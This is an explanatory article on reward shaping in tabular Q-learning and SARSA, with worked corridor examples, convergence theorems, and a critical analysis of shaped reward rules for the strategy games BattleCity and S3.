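# Reward shaping in tabular Q-learning and SARSA: what a changed reward does to learning and to the learned policy

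## What are Q-learning and SARSA, and where does reward enter them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, finds out how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Q-learning and SARSA are two of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. Each keeps a table with one number for every action in every situation, and updates one entry after every step.

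How fast such a learner improves depends heavily on how often it receives reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the learner may explore for a long time before it receives any, so designers often add extra rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. This can speed up learning, but it also changes the quantity that the learner maximises, so the learner may end up behaving differently.

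### The problem both algorithms solve

The standard description of the learner's task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. At each step the learner observes the current state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The transition probabilities determine how likely each next state is.

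"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, advise reading this as a restriction on the state, which has to include everything about the past that affects the future. A reward that depends on what the learner did ten steps ago violates the restriction unless the state includes a record of those ten steps.

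A small example is a corridor of four cells, or states, in a row: 1, 2, 3 and a goal, G. In states 1, 2 and 3 the learner can go left or right, and it always moves one cell in the direction it chose, except that a wall keeps it in state 1 if it goes left there. G is a terminal state, which means that entering it ends the episode and no further reward follows. The step into G gives a reward of 10, and every other step gives 0.

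The learner's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards after discounting. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay, so the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the very next step. In the corridor γ is 0.9. The direct walk from state 1 earns its 10 on the third step, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. Bumping into the wall once before setting off delays the 10 by one step and lowers the return to 7.29.

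Discounting gives the learner a reason to prefer shorter routes to G. With γ = 1, every route that eventually reaches G would have a return of exactly 10, so a direct route would be no better than one that wanders first. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. After a good deal of training it is no better at escaping than before, because a slow escape earns the same return as a quick one.

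### Q-values and the Bellman equation

A policy is a rule that assigns to each state the probability of taking each action. Given a policy, the Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and following the policy afterwards. The optimal Q-values, written Q∗, are the Q-values of the best possible policy.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) point out in *Q-Learning* that a learner with the optimal Q-values can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. It does not have to plan ahead, because each Q-value already includes expected future rewards. Several policies may be optimal, but they all share the same Q-values.

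They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q∗(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r + γ · max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

The sum is over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability p, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is thus its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. The Q-values of a terminal state are zero.

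In the corridor every action leads to exactly one place, so the equation needs no average and is easy to solve backwards from the goal. Going right from state 3 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, so its Q-value is 10. No action in state 3 can beat that, because 10 is the most reward any episode can give. Going right from state 2 gives no immediate reward but leads to state 3, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Likewise, going right from state 1 has a Q-value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

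Going left from state 3 leads to state 2, where the best action has a Q-value of 9, so the Q-value of going left is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Going left from state 2 leads to state 1, where the best action has a Q-value of 8.1, so the Q-value is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Going left in state 1 leaves the agent in state 1, so its Q-value is also 7.29.

| State | Q∗ of left | Q∗ of right | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
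| 1 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 9 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 10 | 1.9 |

The last column shows the action gap, the difference between the Q-value of the best action and that of another action in the same state. Right is the best action in every state, but a learner that goes left loses only time, because it can always turn round. The gaps are therefore small compared with the reward of 10, and an added reward needs to shift the Q-values by only that much to give left a higher Q-value than right.

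### Two update rules that differ in one term

To solve the corridor by hand, we had to know where each action leads and what reward it gives. Q-learning and SARSA are for learners that have neither piece of information and must learn from experience.

Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Model-Free RL*, a set of lecture notes, derives the Q-learning rule from the Bellman equation. For the optimal Q-values, the two sides of the equation are equal. For a table of guesses they generally differ, so a sensible correction is to move the guess on the left some way towards the value on the right, which amounts to a gradient step on the squared difference. The trouble is that the right-hand side contains an average over next states, and the learner does not have the probabilities. The way out is to replace the average with the one next state that actually came up. This gives

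Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The expression r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) is the new estimate, or target. Each update moves the Q-value a fraction α of the way to the target, where α is the step size, between 0 and 1. A small α makes the Q-value an average over many experiences, while α = 1 replaces the old value with the target. Only the entry for the state and action just tried changes.

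SARSA uses the same rule with one term replaced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the learner actually takes in state s′, and SARSA uses that action's Q-value instead of the maximum. SARSA's target equals Q-learning's if a′ has the highest Q-value in s′, and is lower otherwise.

Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. Rummery and Niranjan (1994) introduced SARSA under the name "Modified Connectionist Q-Learning" and tested it with neural networks on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Richard Sutton renamed it SARSA in 1996, after the five things that one update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action.

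Because the two updates differ in one term, their tables come to estimate different things. Q-learning learns the value of an optimal policy no matter what the learner does, which makes it an off-policy method (Poole and Mackworth, 2023, *On-policy Learning*). SARSA is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy the learner is following, including any random actions. Both tables converge to the optimal Q-values if the learner gradually stops taking random actions and some conditions on step sizes and repeated visits hold.

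### Why the learner must sometimes act at random

A learner that always takes the action with the highest Q-value can get stuck on an inferior action. Its early estimates are poor, so it may never retry an action that looked bad the first time. Sutton and Barto tested this on 2,000 randomly generated problems with a single state and ten actions. The greedy learner found the best action in only about a third of them.

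The usual remedy is the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε the learner takes the action with the highest Q-value, and with probability ε it picks at random from all the actions. The random pick can also be the highest-valued action, so in the corridor, with two actions and ε = 0.1, the learner takes the lower-valued action 5% of the time. In the ten-action experiment, a learner with ε = 0.1 usually found the best action but could take it at most 91% of the time, because it never stopped picking at random.

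Softmax exploration makes the amount of randomness depend on the Q-values. It takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where the designer chooses the temperature τ > 0. A high temperature makes all actions nearly equally likely, and a low one makes the rule nearly greedy. With τ = 1 and the optimal Q-values of the corridor, the learner goes right 87% of the time in state 3, where the action gap is 1.9, but only 69% of the time in state 1, where the gap is 0.81.

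The choice between ε-greedy and softmax matters when the reward changes. Suppose the goal gave a reward of 100 instead of 10. Every optimal Q-value would be ten times as large, and the ranking of actions would stay the same. An ε-greedy learner with those Q-values would behave exactly as before, but a softmax learner at the same temperature would hardly explore. In state 1, it would go left about three times in ten thousand.

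### Two updates by hand

Start with a table full of zeros and a step size of 0.5. Suppose that the learner is in state 3 and goes right. It enters G, receives 10, and the episode ends. The Q-values of a terminal state are zero, so the two algorithms make the same update:

Q(3, right) = 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 5

A second arrival at the goal would raise this entry to 7.5 and a third to 8.75, since each arrival halves the remaining distance to 10.

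Now suppose that, with Q(3, right) at 5 and everything else still at zero, the learner goes right from state 2 and arrives in state 3. The reward for this step is 0. Q-learning takes the larger of the two entries for state 3, which is 5:

Q(2, right) = 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25

SARSA needs the next action before it can make the update. If that action is right, SARSA also writes 2.25. If it is an exploratory left, the relevant entry is Q(3, left), which is still zero:

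Q(2, right) = 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0

The learner took the same step and received the same reward in both cases, but only one table now has a value that favors going right from state 2.

In both rules, reward enters only as the r in the target. The 10 at the goal directly affects only the entry for the step that earned it. It affects each earlier step through the Q-values of the state that follows. If the learner walks straight from state 1 to the goal in every episode, Q(3, right) rises above zero in the first episode, Q(2, right) in the second and Q(1, right) in the third.

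### Adding a reward

Before any of that can happen, the learner has to find the goal. Until it does, every target is zero and every update leaves the table unchanged, so a learner that breaks ties at random walks at random. From state 1, such a walk takes 12 steps on average to reach G, while the direct route takes 3. For a corridor with n cells before the goal, the average is n(n + 1) steps, or 420 for twenty cells and 10,100 for a hundred.

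This is a mild case of what Sutton and Barto describe as the problem of sparse reward. In realistic tasks, actions that clearly deserve a reward may be rare, and progress towards the goal may be hard to detect. The learner can then wander aimlessly for long periods, which Marvin Minsky named the "plateau problem" in 1961. Even a learner that reaches the goal may have taken hundreds of steps on the way, with nothing to show which ones helped.

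Shaping is an attempt to fill the silence. The designer keeps the task reward, R, which defines what the learner is supposed to achieve, and adds a shaping reward, F, which pays for steps that look like progress. During training the learner receives the shaped reward, R + F, so the Q-learning rule becomes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ R + F + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

and the SARSA rule changes in the same way. The learner sees only the sum. It has no means of telling which part of a payment came from the task and which part came from the designer's hint.

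Suppose F is 1 for every step from state 2 to state 3 and 0 for every other step. Starting from an empty table, the first step from 2 to 3 now gives Q(2, right) = 0.5 × (0 + 1 + 0) = 0.5. The greedy action in state 2 is then to go right, even though the learner has not yet reached the goal.

But the designer still judges the resulting policy on R alone. From state 1, the best policy has a task return of 8.1. A policy that moves back and forth between states 2 and 3 collects the bonus on every second step but has a task return of zero.

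The word "shaping" also has an older meaning, which Sutton and Barto keep. It comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work on training animals, and it means changing the reward in stages, from one the learner can already earn to the one the trainer cares about. Adding a fixed F is different, because F stays in place and the learner never moves on to the original reward. Sutton and Barto warn that a learner may never achieve the real goal if it gets extra rewards for subgoals that seem to lead there, even though such rewards are tempting and well meant.

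## What is a generalised reward function?

The corridor bonus of 1 rewards a single kind of step. In larger tasks, designers often use a generalised reward function, which is a rule that scores every step from broad features of the situation, such as distances or relative resources, instead of rewarding only the final outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning approach for Real Time Strategy Games Battle city and S3*, Sethy and Patel (2016) trained Q-learning and SARSA to play two computer games, and called one part of the reward "generalised" and the other "conditional". They define neither word, but their conditional rewards depend on an event or a position, while the generalised ones are meant to apply throughout the game.

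Both games run in real time, so the opponent keeps acting while the learner chooses an action. Sethy and Patel wanted a learner that could cope with this without a game simulator or recordings of human play. They published the reward rules for both games as short program listings, so readers can work out the reward each rule gives.

### The BattleCity rule, line by line

In BattleCity, the learner drives a tank across a grid and has to destroy the enemy's tanks or base while protecting its own base. The tank moves in four directions and fires in the direction it last moved.

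The reward rule uses two sensors, one for the enemy tank and one for the enemy base. A sensor reads 2 if its target is in line with the learner's tank and nothing blocks the way, 1 if they are in line but a wall or block stands between them, and 0 if they are not in line. The rule gives a reward or penalty only when a sensor reads 2.

The listing uses two constants, "reward" and "penalty", written below as r and p. In the update rules, r meant the reward for a single step, but here it means only this constant. The straight-line distance to the enemy base is d, and the distance to the enemy tank is e.

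| Lines | When they apply | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | The game has ended | +r for a win, −p otherwise |
| 17–18 | The enemy tank is in clear line | −p |
| 19–21 | The enemy base is in clear line | 2r − d |
| 22 | Every step before the end | −4d, or 0 if the program has not computed d |
| 23–24 | Every step before the end | +4e |

The listing has no closing keywords to mark where blocks end, so it is unclear when lines 22 to 24 apply. The table is based on the assumption that they apply on every step until the game ends, because Sethy and Patel describe them separately from the lines above, as the generalised part of the rule.

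On this reading line 22 has an odd effect. The program sets the distance to zero at the start and computes the distance to the base only in line 20, when the base is in clear line. On every other step, line 22 subtracts four times zero. The whole payment for a step before the end is therefore

4e, plus 2r − 5d if the base is in clear line, minus p if the enemy tank is in clear line.

The task reward R is the payment for winning or losing, and everything else is shaping reward.

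As Sethy and Patel explain, the base terms push the tank towards the enemy base, but only once the tank is in line. Each cell closer to the base then raises the reward per step by 5, or by only 1 if the same move also brings the tank one cell closer to the enemy tank. A tank that is out of line gets no reward for approaching the base.

Being in line adds 2r − 5d, so the tank gains by getting in line only if the base is closer than 2r/5 cells. With r = 100 that distance is 40 cells, more than the length of any map in the experiments. With r = 10 it is 4 cells, and from further away the tank would do better to stay out of line. Sethy and Patel give no value for r, p or the discount factor. Their earlier journal paper, *Reinforcement Learning Approach for Real Time Strategy Games* (2015), has the same rule, also without values.

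### One step of waiting against one win

Some assumed numbers show how the payments compare. Let r be 100. The enemy base is 5 cells away in clear line, and the enemy tank is 10 cells away and out of line (6 cells across and 8 up, say). If the learner's tank spends a step there without ending the game, it receives

2 × 100 − 5 × 5 + 4 × 10 = 215.

Winning gives the tank a reward of 100 once and ends the per-step rewards. Waiting a single step gives it more than twice as much. Even if it were out of line with the base, the tank would get 40 per step for the enemy's distance alone.

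Choosing another r would not help, because a step of waiting in this position gives a reward of 2r + 15, which is more than r for every positive r. The result for r = 100 also does not depend on how one reads the blocks. If lines 22 to 24 belonged to the block for the base, the step would still give 215. If they also applied at the end of the game, a win would give 140, which is still less than 215.

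The waiting tank is an illustration, not something Sethy and Patel report. They report that their learner won more than 90% of games on simple maps. On complex maps, it won about 80% to 90% against an opponent that acted at random, and 60% to 80% against one that followed the tank and fired at it. A learner that had settled into waiting would be unlikely to have won so often.

The mismatch has several possible explanations. The program may have differed from the listing, or training may have been too short for the learner to discover how much reward it could collect by waiting. The opponent also moves, so the same position may not last long, and a random shot may end the game before the tank has collected much reward.

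### The S3 rule

S3 is closer to a conventional strategy game. Each side gathers gold and wood, constructs buildings, trains troops and tries to destroy the other. The end of the game again pays r for a win and costs p otherwise. On every earlier step, the rule makes three comparisons:

| Comparison with the enemy | If the learner has more | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | +r | −p |
| Wood | +r | −p |
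| Number of troops | +2r | −2p |

A learner that leads on all three receives 4r per step, four times the reward for winning. The size of a lead makes no difference, so leading by one piece of gold gives the same reward as leading by a thousand. A tie counts as being behind.

The weights also affect how the learner should spend its resources. Suppose it leads in gold and wood but has fewer troops, so it receives 2r − 2p per step. If it then spends enough on troops to lose both resource leads and gain the lead in troops, it still receives 2r − 2p. The learner therefore has no immediate incentive under this rule to turn a stockpile into an army, although it needs an army to win the game. Any incentive has to come from later rewards, including the one for winning.

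### What the S3 results can show

Sethy and Patel first let each algorithm learn from ten games on a simple map. They then had it play five games on each of three other maps against each of two built-in opponents, while it went on learning. For comparison they used Darmok2, an earlier planning program. A recount of their results table gives these totals for 30 games each:

| Player | Won | Drawn | Lost |
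|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | 23 | 5 | 2 |
| Q-learning | 17 | 4 | 9 |
| Darmok2 | 18 | 3 | 9 |

Sethy and Patel conclude that SARSA gives the best results, and they present the reward function as another major contribution. Both learners used the same reward function, so the table cannot show its effect. Measuring that would require training the same algorithm with only the win-or-loss reward and comparing the results, but they report no such run.

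The comparison with Darmok2 does not fill the gap, because Darmok2 differs from the learners in almost every way. Ontañón, Bonnette and colleagues describe it in *Learning from Human Demonstrations for Real-Time Case-Based Planning* as a program that extracts plans from recorded human games, stores them and adapts them to new situations. Its performance depended on the quality of the demonstrations and of the subgoals its designers supplied. It played BattleCity poorly because it reacted too slowly, so it is a weak baseline for that game.

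One of the planner's subgoals for BattleCity was to get in line with the enemy base. Sethy and Patel write that their method uses no previous knowledge such as human traces, but their reward rule also encourages the agent to get in line with the base, so the designer still supplies that knowledge, now through the reward.

The samples are also small. On the hardest map, against the opponent that builds catapults, SARSA, Q-learning and Darmok2 each won two games out of five. Over all 30 games, SARSA won six more than Q-learning. If the two were equally good and the games were independent, a gap that large or larger in either direction would still occur about one time in six. The games were not independent, because each learner carried its table from one game to the next. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, cites earlier studies which found that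 common practice in the field leads to weak statistical evidence.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports the kind of comparison that is missing here, though with a neural network instead of a table. In Generals.io, two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Eight training runs differed only in their random seeds and their reward. Four received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The other four also received a reward whenever their army or land grew or shrank relative to the opponent's. Unlike in S3, holding a lead brought no extra reward.

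The shaped runs were behind the win-or-loss runs on average for the first 1,500 rounds of training. After 5,000 rounds, or about a day of training, they won 75% of their games against the win-or-loss runs, and after 10,000 they won 65%. By then two of the four shaped runs were level with the win-or-loss run that had started from the same seed. A study with shaped runs alone would have shown steady improvement and no sign that the advantage was shrinking. There were only four runs per reward, and the final lead varied a great deal between seeds.

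In an earlier comparison, *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) also looked at how the trained programs played. They trained ten neural networks with each reward to play µRTS, a simplified strategy game. In the hardest task, the win-or-loss reward gave 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward gave 5 for a win, 7 for each combat unit produced, 1 for each resource harvested, and smaller amounts for buildings and for getting closer to the enemy base.

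Networks trained on the win-or-loss reward averaged −0.07 by that measure, and those trained on the shaped reward averaged 0.08, both close to a draw. The shaped networks had learned skills such as gathering resources and building an army, but not how to win quickly. In a typical game, one of them had still not won after 6,000 time steps. The shaped reward gave more for a single combat unit than for winning, the same imbalance as in the rules for BattleCity and S3.

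### What a reward may depend on

Another complication with the BattleCity rule is what the table records. On the smallest map, 26 cells by 18, Sethy and Patel count 26² × 18² states, or 219,024, which cover only the positions of the two tanks. But some maps also have brick walls that a tank can destroy. Suppose the learner's tank is in line with the enemy base but a brick wall stands between them. The sensor reads 1, and the base terms add nothing to the reward. Once the tank has destroyed the wall, the sensor reads 2, and the base terms add 2r − 5d to the reward for the same position.

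In the table, these two situations are one state with two different rewards, and which reward applies depends on what happened earlier. This breaks the Markov condition. Adding the condition of each wall to the state would restore it, but each brick wall would double the number of states, so ten walls would make the table 1,024 times as large.

What a reward depends on therefore matters as much as how large it is. The possibilities are:

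- The present state, as with a charge for every step that starts in state 1 of the corridor.
- The action, as when Huang and Ontañón paid 1 for each valid attack order.
- The next state, as in BattleCity, where the rule scores the position the tank has just reached. The standard reward function, which *Reward Machines* (2020) writes as r(s, a, s′), may use the present state, the action and the next state together.
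- Time, as with a bonus for reaching the goal before a deadline. *About Time* (2025) deals with rewards that depend on the intervals between events.
- History, as with the brick walls or a bonus for visiting a state for the first time. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) calls such rewards non-Markovian. Rewards for curiosity can be more complicated still, since, as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, note, they are often trainable functions themselves.
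- The learner's own table. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, compute the extra reward from the learner's current value estimates, so the same step can pay one amount early in training and another amount later.

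## Do the algorithms still converge when the reward is changed?

Q-learning and SARSA still converge if the shaping reward F is a fixed function of the state, the action and the next state, but they converge to the Q-values for R + F instead of those for the original reward R. Rewards that change during training are harder to deal with, and some prevent convergence.

### What the theorem for Q-learning requires

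The basic theorem concerns a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. With probability 1, the Q-learning table converges to the optimal Q-values if three conditions hold:

1. The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
2. For each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
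3. The variance of the rewards is bounded.

The first condition is needed because an update changes only the entry for the action just tried. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) gives an example with a single action and a reward of 1 in every state. If the learner can leave some state and never return, the entry for that state stops changing and may stay wrong. Learning in episodes usually avoids this problem, because the learner starts again after reaching a terminal state.

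The second condition keeps the step sizes from shrinking too fast or too slowly. Suppose they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to only 1. In the corridor, Q(3, right) starts at 0 and every target is 10, but the entry never gets past 7.11 because the steps become too small to cover the remaining distance. The requirement that the squares have a finite sum matters when targets are noisy. If the step size stays at 0.5, the latest target always has half the weight in the entry, so the noise never averages out. A step size of 1/n on the n-th visit meets both requirements and makes the entry a plain average of its targets.

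Watkins and Dayan assumed that the rewards were bounded. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, needed only bounded variance, and so did Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*. Tsitsiklis also dropped the earlier proof's implicit assumption that the choice of which entry to update did not depend on past experience. An ε-greedy learner violates that assumption because it uses its table of learned values to choose actions.

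### Why the table converges

The proof uses a property of the Bellman operator, which takes any table, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every entry, and writes the results into a new table. This operator is a contraction, meaning that if two tables differ by at most D in any entry, the new tables differ by at most γD.

This is because the immediate reward is the same in both new tables, so it cancels when an entry in one is subtracted from the same entry in the other. This leaves the difference between the two maxima in the next state, which is at most D. Averaging over next states cannot make it larger, and discounting multiplies it by γ.

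The operator leaves only the optimal Q-values unchanged, and each application brings any other table of Q-values closer to them. In the corridor, a table of zeros has a largest error of 10, which falls to 9, 8.1 and 7.29 over the first three applications and to 0 on the fourth.

Q-learning cannot apply the operator exactly, because each update uses only one sampled next state. Its target is the operator's output plus noise that averages to zero. Tsitsiklis shows that Q-learning still converges. Suppose every entry is within D of its optimal value from some time on. The targets are then within γD of the optimal values on average. Because the step sizes add up to infinity, the weight on the old values shrinks to zero, and because their squares have a finite sum, so does the effect of the noise. If γ is 0.9, all entries therefore end up within, say, 0.95D of their optimal values. The same argument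 then applies with 0.95D in place of D, and repeating it shrinks the bound to zero.

Watkins and Dayan prove convergence differently. They imagine a game played with a deck of cards, each recording one step of experience. To take an action in a state, the player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then flips a coin that comes up heads with probability α. On heads, the player receives the reward on the card and moves to the next state written there, keeping only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. The learner's current Q-values are exactly the optimal values of this game, and as the deck grows, the game comes to resemble the real problem.

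### What a fixed shaping reward changes

In the contraction argument the reward cancelled, so the operator for R + F is a contraction with the same factor γ. The theorem therefore applies to the shaped reward as it did to the task reward. Only the expected reward for each state and action changes, from the average of R to

average of R + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · F(s, a, s′).

Suppose going right from state 2 of the corridor succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise left the learner where it was. A bonus of 1 for arriving in state 3 would then add 0.8 to the expected reward of going right. It would also add noise, but with a variance of only 0.16. With finitely many states and actions, a fixed F takes finitely many values, so its variance is always bounded. Tsitsiklis notes that the proof still works when the reward and the next state are correlated, as they are here.

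In the ordinary corridor, the bonus of 1 for going from state 2 to state 3 gives the new optimal values shown in the third column:

| State and action | Q-learning, R | Q-learning, R + F | SARSA with ε = 0.1, R | SARSA with ε = 0.1, R + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 7.29 | 8.1 | 7.10 | 7.94 |
| 1, right | 8.1 | 9 | 7.94 | 8.86 |
| 2, left | 7.29 | 8.1 | 7.10 | 7.94 |
| 2, right | 9 | 10 | 8.91 | 9.95 |
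| 3, left | 8.1 | 9 | 7.94 | 8.86 |
| 3, right | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Right is still the best action in every state, but the action gap in state 3 has shrunk from 1.9 to 1. A large enough bonus would make left the best action there, and Q-learning would converge to the resulting Q-table just as reliably.

Csáji and Monostori (2008) prove in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* that changing the reward by at most δ changes the optimal values by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ when γ = 0.9. A bonus of 1 on every step of a task that never ends reaches this limit. The corridor bonus changes no value by more than 1, which is far below the limit.

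Without discounting (γ = 1), an added reward can prevent convergence. The usual contraction argument no longer applies, so Tsitsiklis instead assumes either that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state, or that any policy that might not do so has a return of −∞ from at least one starting state. The second assumption also requires the table entries to stay bounded. In the example, going back and forth between states 2 and 3 for the bonus has an infinite return, so there is no finite table to converge to, and the entries grow without limit.

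### SARSA and fading exploration

Because SARSA is on-policy, what it converges to depends on how the learner explores. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) prove one result for exploration that fades and another for exploration that continues.

If exploration fades to nothing but the learner still tries every action infinitely often, SARSA converges to the optimal Q-values, under the same conditions on step sizes and variance as Q-learning. The proof writes SARSA's target as Q-learning's target plus a correction:

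γ · [ Q(s′, a′) − max Q(s′, ·) ]

The correction is zero when the next action is greedy, so its average goes to zero as random actions become rarer. The contraction argument still holds when there is an error, as long as the error goes to zero.

The two requirements are in tension, but the schedule ε = c/n meets both, where n counts the visits to the current state and c is between 0 and 1. The probabilities c/n add up to infinity, so the random picks never stop, but they become extremely rare. With c = 0.5, the learner makes only about seven random picks in its first million visits to a state. A schedule of c/n² would shrink too fast, because its sum is finite and the learner would eventually stop exploring.

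For softmax exploration, the right schedule depends on the size of the rewards. Singh and colleagues set 1/τ to ln n divided by the current gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in the state. If a designer instead fixes the divisor at 2, then in state 3 of the corridor, where the gap is 1.9 once the table is close to its limit, the learner goes left with a probability of about 1/n^0.95. These probabilities have an infinite sum, as required. Doubling all rewards raises the gap to 3.8 and changes the probability to about 1/n^1.9, which has a finite sum. The learner then stops trying left after finitely many visits, and the theorem no longer applies. Q-learning has the same problem because it also needs to try every action in every state infinitely often. A schedule that worked for R may therefore lower the temperature too fast for R + F.

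If ε stays fixed, SARSA converges to the values of the best policy that explores that much. The last two columns of the table show these values for ε = 0.1. They are slightly lower than the optimal values because one action in twenty goes the wrong way. The ranking of actions stays the same in this corridor, but exploration can change it in other problems. Singh and colleagues describe a problem with three states in which going right is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9 without exploration. When half of the actions are exploratory, going right is worth 58.6 and going left 58.8, because going right leads to a state where a random action can greatly reduce the return.

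The proof for fixed ε works because an ε-greedy average of Q-values never changes by more than the largest change in any Q-value. Softmax at a fixed temperature lacks this property, as Littman and Szepesvári (1996) point out in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*. Take τ = 1 and two actions with Q-values of 2 and 0, whose softmax average is 1.762. If the values change by 0.1 each, to 2.1 and −0.1, the average rises by 0.119 to 1.881, and the change is still 0.107 after discounting by 0.9. Differences between Q-tables can therefore grow from one update to the next. This means the contraction argument cannot rule out that SARSA diverges with softmax, though the example does not show that it does.

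### Rewards that do not stay fixed

Random noise is the easiest case. If the designer uses a fair coin toss to add +5 or −5 to every reward, the expected rewards stay the same and the variance is bounded. With suitable step sizes, Q-learning converges to the same Q-table as without the noise, though it takes longer.

If F changes during training but approaches a fixed function, the table still converges to the values for the final reward, because the difference between F and that function is another error that vanishes, like SARSA's correction. A designer who removes the bonus after a while will therefore eventually get the optimal values for R, but this may take a long time. With step sizes of 1/n, a bonus of 1 given on the first 1,000 visits still contributes 0.1 to the entry after 10,000 visits and 0.01 after 100,000.

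If the reward keeps drifting, the algorithm has no final Q-table to converge to. Csáji and Monostori prove that Q-learning still ends up within a bounded distance of a fixed table, provided the changes in rewards and transition probabilities stay bounded in the limit. *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs* contains a similar result for transition probabilities that vary slightly.

If only the reward changes, and it always stays within δ of some fixed reward, the Q-learner's table ends up within δ/(1 − γ) of the optimal values for the fixed reward. This follows from a comparison with two more Q-learners that copy every step of the first, one always receiving δ more than the fixed reward and the other δ less. Both converge, and the first learner's table ends up between theirs. In the corridor, the smallest action gap is 0.81, so the actions are ranked correctly as long as every entry is within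 0.405 of its optimal value. With γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees the right policy only if δ is less than about 0.04.

Shrinking step sizes make it harder for the learner to track a changing reward. If the step size is 1/n and the reward changes permanently after 1,000 visits, the new targets need another 1,000 visits to carry as much weight as the old ones. Singh and colleagues note a similar tension in SARSA with persistent exploration, where in the limit the learner keeps exploring but can no longer learn from what it finds.

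The contraction argument is most likely to break down when the reward depends on the learner's own table. Two tables then produce two different rewards, so the reward no longer cancels. If changing the table by D can change F by up to LD, the contraction factor becomes γ + L in the worst case. The argument works only if γ + L < 1, so with γ = 0.9, L must be less than 0.1.

Suppose the designer adds 0.2 times the learner's current estimate of the best Q-value in the next state. The target becomes

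r + (0.9 + 0.2) · max Q(s′, a′),

which amounts to a discount factor of 1.1. In the corridor, once the learner has found the goal, each trip back and forth between states 2 and 3 raises the entries for both, and the table grows without limit. Other rewards of this kind do converge, but each needs its own proof. Adamczyk and colleagues give one for their bootstrapped reward in the tabular case.

### Constant step sizes and the scale of the reward

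In practice, designers often keep the step size constant, which violates the second condition. In the corridor this does no harm to Q-learning, because every target is exact once the later entries are right. With noisy rewards, however, the entries keep fluctuating. If the targets for an entry have variance σ² and are independent of each other, the entry itself eventually has variance

σ² · α/(2 − α).

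Suppose the goal reward is 10 plus or minus 5, decided by a coin toss, and α is 0.1. Then Q(3, right) fluctuates around 10 with a standard deviation of 1.15, more than half the action gap of 1.9. If the coin toss adds or subtracts 50 instead, the standard deviation is 11.5, and the table will often rank left above right. Reducing the standard deviation to about 1.1 requires a step size of 0.001. The entry then needs 693 visits to move halfway to a new value, compared with 7 at α = 0.1.

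Adding a large, noisy shaping reward can make the learned ranking of actions unreliable when the task's own gaps between action values are small. Multiplying every reward by 10 would not have this effect, because the gaps would grow along with the noise.

Nanda and Chen prove a general bound for Q-learning with a constant step size, for an exploration rule that mixes softmax with uniformly random actions. With rewards no larger than 1, the expected square of the largest error after k steps is at most

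3 · (initial error)² · (1 − c₁α)^k + c₂α + smaller terms,

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the problem and on how much the learner explores. The first term dies out and the second remains. For rewards up to 10, one can divide everything by 10, including the temperature, apply the bound and scale back up. The bound on the squared error is then 100 times as large.

### How long convergence takes, and what a computer has checked

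The classical theorems do not bound the number of steps needed. Nanda and Chen's bound implies that this number grows as 1/ξ², where ξ is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about four times as many steps. For a fixed exploration policy, *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which the number of steps grows as 1/((1 − γ)⁴ξ²). Under that result, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of steps by 10,000. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan depend less on γ.

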